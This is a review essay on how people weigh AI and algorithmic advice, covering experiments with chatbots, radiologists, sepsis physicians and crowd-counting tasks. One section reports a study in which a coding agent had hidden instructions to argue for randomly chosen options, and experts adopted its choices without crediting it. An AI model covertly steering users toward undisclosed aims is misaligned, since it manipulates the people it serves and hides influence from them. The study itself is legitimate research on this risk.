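Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Checking depended much more on the person than on the question: 82 participants visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never did. People with more trust in chatbots checked elsewhere less often. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so whether people checked may have affected their trust.

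People's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (p = 0.030), and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large, although it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made people readier to accept advice whether it was right or wrong, a change in response bias. Warmth had no detectable effect on overall accuracy, and when a chatbot is right half the time, extra agreement hurts about as often as it helps.

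Checking also did not clearly improve accuracy. People who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The wrong answers were common mistakes in search results, so a search could easily have confirmed them. People who consulted more AI tools did better overall, but not particularly on the questions where they consulted more of them, so they may have been more capable to begin with.

Other humanlike features made less difference. *More Isn't Always Better* gave some of its three-advisor panels names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone, and found no average effect on accuracy or on how often people switched.

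### Is it a mistake to follow a machine rigged to fail?

All these experiments except the one on panels set the machine's error rate artificially, so it is hard to infer from them that people give machines too much weight in general. Suppose someone expects a chatbot to be right about films 80% of the time. Unpaid participants without AI in Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 3 were right on about 41% of the questions they attempted. Someone with that record would be reasonable to accept the chatbot's answers, but will do badly if a researcher has chosen which questions it gets wrong.

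The fall in "I don't know" answers is especially open to this objection. Someone who thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right should give it, even if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right. If they did, people would mostly be replacing them with right answers.

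The results of the puzzle experiment can even be read as people using the chatbot too little. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way however accurate the chatbot was, access would help as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, 26 points fewer than the chatbot alone. Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the machine is better. For example, in an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time, and when participants overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

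In some studies, people's reliance on the advice is harder to excuse. People who accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle could have found the mistake with a little arithmetic, and the results of the group working alone show that many of them were capable of it. The same is true of the people whom a chatbot steered into the worse index fund in Greubel and colleagues' experiment. An advisor's good reputation is a reason to give its answer some weight, but very little once a calculation shows the answer is wrong. Whether people should have done the calculation depends on how much effort it takes and how serious a mistake would be, and in an unpaid laboratory task a mistake had almost no consequences for them.

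The effect of payment suggests that people gave the advice too much weight partly to save effort. In the three film studies, paying participants a few cents raised the accuracy of people with AI every time, but raised the accuracy of people without AI in only one study. Paid and unpaid participants had the same advice available, so the unpaid ones probably weren't making the best use of what they knew. But the researchers didn't record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, so some of the gain may have come from better information.

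Higher confidence is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems. A person who expects the AI to be right 76% of the time can reasonably report 76% confidence, even if the questions are rigged. The puzzle experiments provide stronger evidence because people could check the answers. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who had more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In the third, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong on a puzzle, though they were still right more often when they felt surer.

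People also accept a model's own mistakes, not just errors that researchers plant. In one condition of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's output adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The 122 items came from a low-confidence subset, where mistakes matter most for a system that relies on people for help. This is good evidence that people struggle to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones on hard items, but it doesn't show how much weight they should give the model across all items.

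### Why do the results differ from those for classifiers?

Part of the difference comes from how researchers count. Berger and colleagues found that people accepted 34% of right advice, but they counted only the cases where the person would otherwise have been wrong. The 93% in the puzzle experiment includes answers that people would have reached anyway. A fairer measure compares the groups with and without the chatbot. By that measure, right answers from the chatbot prevented about 46% of the errors people would have made alone, and wrong answers led people to miss about 31% of the puzzles they would have got right alone. These figures cover all the puzzles, including the many on which people never opened the chat.

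The share of right answers that people lose to wrong advice can be compared more widely:

| Experiment | Advice | First answer recorded? | Right answers lost to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | Mostly classifiers | In six of the ten | 20% |
| *More Isn't Always Better*, one advisor | Decision tree with a written explanation | Yes | 27% to 51%, depending on the task |
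| *More Isn't Always Better*, three unanimous advisors | Decision trees with written explanations | Yes | 58% to 79%, depending on the task |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | GPT-4o, on request | No | About 31% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid participants | Step 3.5 Flash | No | About 67% |

Where people recorded no first answer, the figure is estimated from the difference between separate groups, so the comparison is rough. It still rules out some simple explanations. Recording an answer first does not always protect people, since those who did so still gave up most of their right answers when a unanimous panel disagreed. A fluent explanation does not always persuade people either. The task also matters. With one advisor and the same procedure, participants accepted 59% of the right advice that conflicted with their own answer when predicting incomes, but only 36% when predicting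 reoffending, which is about the same as in Berger and colleagues' datasets.

Researchers have varied, within single experiments, whether people judge before or after seeing the advice. Judging first can make people less likely to accept both good and bad advice, so the order could help explain both patterns. But neither the film studies nor the puzzle experiments varied the order, so they can't show how much of their results it explains.

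The effect of order is also hard to separate from the effect of having an opinion at all. Someone who has never seen *Like a Cat on a Highway* has no opinion to defend, and if they had to guess first, they would have an answer on record but little reason to keep it. An experiment would need to vary people's knowledge and the order separately to tell which matters more.

There is better evidence on the form of advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people checked whether AI-generated sentences were true. The researchers varied whether an assistant showed search results, selected evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. Showing only search results and evidence avoided over-reliance, while adding the assistant's verdict and confidence caused it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered smaller parts of a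 question without seeing the model's answer also showed less sign of over-reliance. These experiments show that giving people a ready-made answer affects over-reliance, but they don't show whether fluency does too. Testing that would require comparing a classifier's bare label with a chatbot's fluent reply that gives the same answer.

Whether people ask for the advice seems to matter less in the film studies. People stopped answering "I don't know" to about the same extent when the answer appeared automatically in Study 4 as when they had to request it in Study 3, but the two studies had different participants. Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment compared automatic and requested advice directly, but people there chose when to ask.

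None of these experiments varied how the researchers sampled the errors. The classifiers in Berger and colleagues' datasets were right 77% of the time on average. The chatbots in the puzzle and warmth experiments were right about half the time, and the one in the film studies was almost never right. To separate the effect of error sampling from the effect of using a chatbot, researchers would need to give randomly chosen groups the same chatbot and the same kind of question, vary the error rate between groups, and tell each group what rate to expect. If people still copied a chatbot they knew was usually wrong, they would clearly be giving it too much weight.

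## Do experts weigh machine advice better than novices?

Many people think experts give machine advice too little weight and novices give it too much. This is hard to test, partly because "expert" can mean someone who is accurate without help, someone with professional standing (a degree, a licence, years in a job), or someone who believes they are skilled. A person who is an expert in one sense is often an expert in the others, but not always. A radiologist with twenty years' experience may read X-rays less accurately than a younger colleague, and either may misjudge their own skill.

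How much weight people should give advice depends on how accurate they are without it, so professional standing matters only if it goes with accuracy. But people's belief in their own skill affects how much weight they actually give advice. In Zonca and colleagues' experiments, the more overconfident participants discounted advice more.

Experts should usually give advice less weight than novices do, so a lower weight doesn't show that they are underweighting it. Suppose an expert's typical error is 10, a novice's is 20 and a machine's is 10, with all errors independent. The best weights on the machine's advice are then 0.5 for the expert and 0.8 for the novice. If the expert uses 0.3 and the novice 0.4, the novice underweights the advice more, despite giving it more weight than the expert does. The expert's typical error is then 7.6, compared with a best possible 7.1, and the novice's is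 12.6, compared with a best possible 8.9.

Experts also give up more accuracy than novices by copying the machine. Copying would give either person an error of 10, which is 2.9 above the lowest error the expert could achieve but only 1.1 above the novice's lowest.

The best-known evidence for the common view that experts give machine advice less weight than novices do comes from Logg and colleagues' work on algorithm appreciation. One experiment compared lay participants with professionals who worked on national security for the US government and made forecasts regularly. The professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight, which made them less accurate. They also discounted advice from people, so the cause was probably confidence in their own judgment more than distrust of algorithms. But Logg and colleagues chose the professionals for their jobs, so the result shows that people with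 professional standing can underweight advice and is weaker evidence about people who are unusually accurate.

### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

The most detailed test with professionals comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients of Stanford's hospitals. The experiment varied whether they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both, or neither. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

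The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier published in 2019 and trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It reported a probability for each abnormality and did not use the patient's clinical history. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists, who had seen both the X-ray and the history.

By this standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, which means that if you picked one patient with an abnormality and one without, it would give the first a higher probability of abnormality 85% of the time. The best combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have scored 0.88. Most radiologists could therefore have improved by copying the AI, and improved further by combining its prediction with their own reading.

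On average, the AI's predictions didn't improve their answers, while clinical history brought those answers 4% closer to the specialists' judgment. They did use the predictions, which reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. If everyone had closed the same share of the gap, that would be a weight of advice of about 0.18, less than half the average of 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis.

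The result doesn't seem to be due to low effort or unfamiliarity with the AI. Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Before they started, all of them read about the AI's past performance and saw its output for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

On average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of an abnormality was below 20%, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The predictions also improved accuracy when radiologists were unsure on their own, and reduced it when they were already confident that there was no abnormality.

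The harm is puzzling because an uncertain prediction contains little information, and someone who used it correctly would at worst ignore it. If the radiologists had only given the AI's predictions too little weight, they would have benefited less than they could have, but they would not have become less accurate.

### Two errors in combining evidence

To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. Their model uses odds, the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. The model is:

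log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would measure the strength of the AI's evidence given what they knew from their own reading. The researchers tested for two departures from this. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, so the person gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. Signal dependence neglect means treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it partly repeats what the person has already seen, which is an easy mistake to make when both assessments are based on the same X-ray.

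Suppose a radiologist, Dana, recommends follow-up whenever she thinks the chance of disease is above one in three. This is the right threshold if missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, which was the typical trade-off among the radiologists in the experiment. Dana thinks a patient has a 20% chance of disease. An AI then examines a different scan of the same patient, so its evidence is independent of hers, and gives a prediction that is eight times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent. Her odds should rise from 0.25 to 2, a probability of 67%.

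If Dana has automation neglect, with b at 0.26 and d at 1, her estimate reaches only 30% and she doesn't recommend follow-up. That is a mistake, but she would have made it without the AI too. If the AI's evidence were 20 times more likely with disease than without it, her estimate would reach 35% and she would correctly recommend follow-up. Automation neglect moves her part of the way from her own estimate to the correct one, so she can't cross her threshold unless the correct estimate has crossed it too. Any change the advice makes to her decision is therefore an improvement, given what she could know. Overweighting can make her decision worse, because it can carry her across the threshold when the correct estimate stays below it.

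Now suppose Dana and the AI look at the same X-ray, which shows a faint shadow. Imagine 1,000 patients:

| Patients | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow, AI says 20% | 10 | 40 |
| Faint shadow, AI says something else | 20 | 30 |
| No shadow | 20 | 880 |

Among patients with a shadow, 30 in 100 have the disease, so Dana starts at 30% and would not recommend follow-up. The AI, which has assessed the same shadow, predicts 20%. Of the 50 patients who have a shadow and get this prediction, 10 have the disease, so she should lower her estimate to 20%.

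But only 5% of all patients have the disease, so a prediction of 20% looks like a warning if Dana considers it on its own. Patients with the disease get this prediction 4.75 times as often as patients without it. If she treats that as fresh evidence and gives it full weight, she counts the shadow twice, and her estimate rises from 30% to 67%. With b at 0.26, her estimate rises only to 39%, but that is still enough for her to recommend follow-up, when she would have made the right decision without the AI.

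In this example, automation neglect reduces the harm from double counting. Telling Dana to trust the AI more would therefore help her with the first patient but worsen her mistake about the second.

The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers included both errors, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. Here b multiplies a measure of the AI's evidence that ignores the overlap, so 0.26 does not mean that radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. When Agarwal and colleagues allowed for the overlap, they estimated b at 0.53 and d at 1.02. That version fitted the data much less well, and it could not reproduce the harm from uncertain predictions.

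The researchers also sorted individual readings by what the theory predicted. In 23% of them, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence would move a radiologist in the wrong direction, as it did Dana. In these cases the AI's predictions increased the average distance from the specialists' verdict by 0.042, compared with an overall average distance of 0.22. In another 25%, the theory predicted that radiologists would move in the right direction without going too far, and the distance fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52%, it predicted that they would move in the right direction but possibly too far, and the distance rose by 0.032. Weighted by how common they were, these changes add up to nearly zero.

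This partly supports the common view, since these professionals did underweight the AI, but correcting only that error would not have been enough. The experiment included no novices, so it can't show whether lay people make the same errors more often. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier laboratory research in which people also failed to allow for overlapping information, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to doctors.

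### Should the radiologist see the prediction at all?

If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, a hospital could let the AI decide the clearest cases and give radiologists its predictions for the rest. Agarwal and colleagues used radiologists' actual behavior to calculate whether, for each X-ray, a hospital should accept the AI's answer, ask a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction, or ask one who does.

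Showing radiologists the AI's prediction was rarely the best choice. The predictions helped them most when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, but in those cases the AI alone was more accurate than a radiologist who had seen its prediction. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without its prediction. They also took about 4% longer when they had the predictions.

The best division of work between radiologists and AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than about $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate arrangement led to fewer costly errors than leaving every case to unaided radiologists, and saved about $4.90 of the $10 cost of each reading.

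The case for having radiologists and AI work separately is specific to this kind of machine and this way of using it. The 2019 classifier gave only a probability, so radiologists had to work out how much of its evidence was new. The researchers say their conclusion may not hold for generative AI. A system that could point to a shadow and explain why it looked harmless might make double counting less likely, but this experiment didn't test one. The comparison also slightly favours people, because the specialists who set the standard had seen the clinical history and the AI had not.

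### Experts who followed a coin flip

In a trial with a much newer system, experts hardly held on to their own judgment. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic and the third was in its fellowship programme.

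The practitioners had to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory service for its members. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices they made about the analysis, each between two defensible options. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. They could compare changes over time or compare farms directly with statistical adjustments. They could estimate the effect for enrolled farms or for the whole membership, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

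For each participant and choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data. Participants didn't know about the coin flips, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

Some participants would have chosen the same option anyway, so a better measure of influence compares participants whose agents favoured opposite options. The share choosing a given option was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it, so the coin flips determined most of these choices. Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

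The agent's view of the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect, 17 points (p = 0.069). The agent influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service using only the options the agent had favoured in those choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A manager who checked only whether the recommendation followed from the numbers would have missed this influence.

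The participants' accounts would not have revealed it either. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been sincere, since people who find an argument convincing can reasonably see the conclusion as their own. The trial doesn't show which participants were persuaded and which just went along.

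The trial shows that the experts deferred to the agent, since their own views had little effect on choices that are supposed to depend on expert judgment. It does not show that they over-relied on it. When two options are equally defensible, choosing the agent's does not lower expected accuracy, and a busy analyst might sensibly save their effort for something else.

Deference of this kind matters more when many people use the same agent. If ten analysts all follow the same agent, their agreement is worth little more than a single opinion, as with a panel of advisors that are copies of one model. Someone who reads their ten reports without knowing this would make Dana's mistake of counting the same evidence repeatedly.

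The participants were experts by most ordinary tests. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that they had passed a test of causal inference, 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But the trial had only 50 participants, all fairly expert, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it had no novices for comparison.

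The participants also had good reason to respect the agent's technical work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent, compared with 55% of those done without it. The comparison is weak, because only 11 people worked without the agent and, according to 新智元, they had chosen to. Still, if an agent writes better code than you do, it is natural to respect its opinions about what to measure too, although its technical record is much weaker evidence that those opinions are sound.

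We can't tell from one trial why these analysts deferred to their AI while the radiologists underweighted theirs. The radiologists had their own reading of the X-ray and received only a probability from the AI. The analysts were making choices where neither option was wrong, and the agent advising them gave arguments and was also doing much of the work. It was also far more capable than the radiologists' 2019 classifier. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

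### Doctors who improved on bad advice

In treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, experts made better use of an AI that was often wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. The physicians decided how much fluid to give or remove and how much medication to use to raise the patient's blood pressure.

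The AI compared each patient with similar past patients and estimated the risk of death under twelve treatment plans. In records of 6,928 patients it had not seen in training, its recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done. That advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case, where doctors most want help.

The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see the plan with the lowest estimated risk, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. A panel of five sepsis specialists had rated every possible plan beforehand.

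| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it, and significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians without advice, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

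Physicians who saw the AI's advice chose exactly the plan it recommended in 27% of cases, while unaided physicians chose that plan in 8%. The increase was not clearly different for good and bad recommendations, so counting only full acceptance would suggest that the quality of the advice made little difference to physicians.

Physicians' choices of neighbouring plans, however, varied with the quality of the recommendation. When the recommendation was poor, the share who chose a plan one step away from it, such as the same medication with a little more fluid, rose from 26% to 39%. When it was good, that share fell from 49% to 21%. With poor advice, the neighbouring plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". Several physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

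This is encouraging, but there were only six cases, and the pattern may depend on where the best plans were. If they were usually one step away from the AI's bad recommendations, a physician who moved partway towards the recommendation for no good reason would sometimes have landed on the best plan. The results for the other formats were less encouraging. When the AI suggested options to consider, physicians chose them more often, whether they were good or bad. When it wrongly listed a good treatment among the options to avoid, the share of physicians who chose that treatment fell from 16% to 4%.

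### What does expertise protect against?

Expertise seems to help most when a person can find something wrong with the advice. The sepsis physicians knew what the treatments did, so they could see that a plan needed more fluid. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) found something similar among 20 professionals with varying skill in data science, who thought aloud as they took a company's hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even when that meant finishing less. Twenty people are too few for a precise estimate, and thinking aloud may have encouraged them to check more than usual.

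Expertise helps much less when nothing about the advice looks wrong. The causal-inference practitioners could have spotted a coding error, but there was no error to find in a sound argument for one of two sound options. Older research on people shows a similar weakness. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience valued houses after seeing asking prices researchers had altered. The agents' valuations shifted towards those prices as much as undergraduates' did.

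Skilled people can have more to lose from using machine advice. In another study that The Transmitter describes, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used it. Six is a small group, but the result makes sense if those readers had been finding cancers that the software missed, since weaker readers would have found fewer of these on their own. Conversely, in Berger and colleagues' datasets, the least accurate participants gained most when a second person settled disagreements with the machine.

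Professional experience and education can also affect how people use machine advice in different ways. *Beyond Black Boxes* tested AI help with business strategy. An AI agent didn't improve the quality of people's work on average, but it improved the work of experienced managers without making them overconfident. Participants with the most education, such as those with PhDs, changed their beliefs more, but their work didn't improve. Experience of making strategic decisions may help people judge a strategy in a way that general education doesn't, although the managers and the PhDs presumably differed in other ways too.

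The radiology experiment most directly compares the three meanings of expertise. About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI's help. According to follow-up research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor accuracy without help reliably predicted who would improve. Radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. This fits the rule for accepting a machine's choice, which requires comparing its chance of being right with one's own. A mediocre radiologist who knows which of their readings are doubtful can make that comparison better than an excellent one who is equally sure of all of them.

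## Do people lean on the machine more when the task is hard, and should they?

When a question feels hard, people have good reason to doubt their own answer. Older research on advice from other people found that they give it more weight on harder tasks. But the best weight for machine advice depends on how much more accurate the machine is than the person, and some questions that are hard for people are also hard for machines. Giving the machine more weight on harder questions is justified only when its accuracy advantage is larger on those questions.

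### Hard for whom?

Suppose Elena estimates how many people appear in photographs, with help from counting software. If her errors and the software's are independent, the formula for the best weight gives these results:

| Photograph | Elena's typical error | Software's typical error | Best weight on the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, good light | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Large crowd, good light | 30% | 10% | 0.9 |
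| Large crowd, fog | 30% | 30% | 0.5 |

The large crowd in good light is hard only for Elena, so she should rely almost entirely on the software. The crowd in fog is hard for both, so the best weight on the software's estimate falls back to 0.5. Elena may feel equally unsure about both crowds, because her feeling reflects only her own error. If she gives the software a weight of 0.9 whenever she feels unsure, her typical error on foggy photographs is 27%, compared with 21% if she averaged the two estimates.

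Fog would probably also mislead Elena and the software in the same direction. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging is still the best policy, but it reduces her error only to 26%.

People can also rely on the machine more when a task is hard and still rely on it too little. Similarly, novices can give advice more weight than experts do and still fall further short of the weight they should give it.

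Some cases that are hard for a machine are easy for a person. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, describes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at an American chain of car-parts shops. Letting people adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The adjustments helped most for products that had high margins, came from large suppliers or had little sales history. An algorithm has little data on a new product, but an experienced buyer may know how well similar products sold.

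### Counting people in crowds

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran an early set of experiments on difficulty, reported in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, using a task much like Elena's. About 1,500 participants estimated how many people appeared in each of ten photographs. The true numbers ranged from 15 to 5,000, and each easy photograph was an enlarged quarter of a hard one. After a first estimate, participants saw advice and could revise their answer. A label attributed the advice either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. The researchers actually supplied the numbers under both labels, and in the first two experiments the advice was always exactly right.

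In the first experiment, people gave the crowd's advice 0.13 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, and the algorithm's advice 0.17 more. Most of the effect of difficulty was therefore not specific to machine advice. On easy photographs, people gave advice 0.11 more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a crowd. In the second experiment, where each person saw both labels, the algorithm label made no clear difference on easy photographs, but its effect was still larger on hard ones.

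The advice was perfect, so the best weight was 1 throughout, and giving the advice more weight always made people more accurate. But people couldn't have known the advice was perfect, so the first two experiments can't show whether they rely on advice sensibly when a task is hard.

The third experiment is more informative because half of the advice was twice the true number. On easy photographs, people gave correct advice more weight than doubled advice, by 0.11 when it came from the crowd and about 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. The published coefficients suggest that this difference nearly vanished on hard photographs. Difficulty made people more willing to accept advice but less able to notice when it was wrong, since anyone can see that a picture of 15 people doesn't show 30, but few people can tell a crowd of 2,000 from one of 4,000.

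### Puzzles that most people get wrong

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested 27 people on up to 16 difficult Raven matrices each, visual puzzles in which the solver works out which panel completes a pattern. Participants answered each puzzle, then could revise their answer after seeing an AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, answered one block of puzzles, and DCNet, a neural network for visual reasoning, answered the other. Participants saw a message on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

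On their own, participants were right on 37.0% of the puzzles, and after seeing the AI's answer they were right on 49.8%. The AI's past accuracy was 76%, though it may have done better or worse on these puzzles. If it matched that record, copying its answers would have added 39 points, and participants gained about a third of that.

The explanations did not help. Accuracy was 48.8% after people saw them, while average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

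In a second study, 100 other people tried ten hard puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six. People working alone scored 24.6%. The groups that saw the AI's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, close to the 60% they would have got by always copying it. These participants may have made fuller use of the advice than those in the first study because they did not have to commit to an answer first. They were also worse at the puzzles, so they had more reason to follow the advice.

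A question that is hard to answer can still be fairly easy to check. In a third study, 80 people answered LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers again chose the questions so that 60% of its answers were right. People who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read its explanations scored 72.5%, well above the model's 60%. The group that read explanations ended with the right answer on 89% of the questions the model got right and 48% of those it got wrong.

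When people read a written argument, they may spot a flaw in verbal logic more easily than a mistake about a visual pattern. But the two tasks used different models, so the difference may not come from the task alone. When people can check an argument, they don't have to decide how much to trust its source, and they have no reason to accept an answer on trust just because the question is hard.

### Using AI for easy tasks

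People also consult AI on tasks that almost everyone finds easy. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. Each type of task had an easier and a harder version, and people could finish either in under five minutes without help.

With a chatbot available, participants used it on 57% of the harder tasks and 38% of the easier ones. They were right to use it more on the harder tasks, but they still used it often on the easier ones, where it slowed people down. When the researchers assigned people to work with or without the chatbot, the easier tasks took 70 seconds with it and 60 seconds without it.

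Across all the tasks, the chatbot saved an average of 7.5 seconds, while a separate group of participants had predicted it would save 55.7. People predicted fairly well how long they would take alone, but they expected a task to take 43 seconds with the chatbot when it actually took 86. Writing the prompt took more than half of that time. The chatbot also saved some mental effort, but less than people expected.

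Yu and colleagues also argue that people underestimate how often they use AI. Participants who only read the tasks chose AI for 33% of them, while those who did the tasks used it on 47%. But the first group said how they would *prefer* to complete each task, which may differ from how they expected to complete it. Someone who would rather do their own arithmetic may still use a chatbot that is already open on the screen, especially in a paid online study.

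Habit seems to matter too. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without the chatbot. On the easy tasks that followed, people who had used the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone.

These experiments measured whether people used AI, and found that people lost time by using it. They don't show that people gave its answers too much weight. A chatbot's answer to 27 + 56 deserves nearly full weight, so the only mistake is spending time asking for it.

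### Do people notice which tasks are hard for the machine?

To adjust correctly for difficulty, people have to learn where the machine fails. Researchers call an AI's uneven abilities a "jagged frontier", because the AI can fail on tasks that people find easy and succeed on tasks they find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how 577 American adults responded to this unevenness when using an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions.

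Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants could then bid to use the tool on new diagrams. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it, wrote a prompt and earned 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. The best bid under this rule is whatever using the tool is worth to you, which is 30 cents if you think you have a 60% chance of success and don't mind the risk or the work.

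The bids therefore measure how much people valued access to the tool. They do not measure weight of advice, because participants had no answer of their own to revise and could not earn the 50 cents by drawing the diagram themselves.

Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants bid less than the tool's record seemed to justify, and their bids fell by only 6 cents, rather than 20, as errors rose from one to five. They may have disliked risk or the effort of writing a prompt, or doubted that their own prompts would work.

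Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to lower people's bids more than failures on complex ones. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never followed news and stories about AI did bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

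The small difference in average bids doesn't show whether people learned the pattern. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams should bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, and someone who had seen it fail on complex diagrams should do the reverse. Both could have the same average bid whether they made good use of what they had learned or ignored it completely.

### How sure are people of their own answers?

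After answering a question, people can't observe how likely they are to be wrong, so they have to go by how sure they feel. In the staged puzzle experiment, people who felt surer switched to the AI's answer less often. That is sensible only if people are right more often when they feel surer.

Suppose two people each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a machine answers 75% correctly. One is 60% sure of each answer, so she defers to the machine and scores 75%. The other is 85% sure of each answer, so he keeps his own answers and scores 60%. They have the same skill and the same information about the machine, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from his overconfidence.

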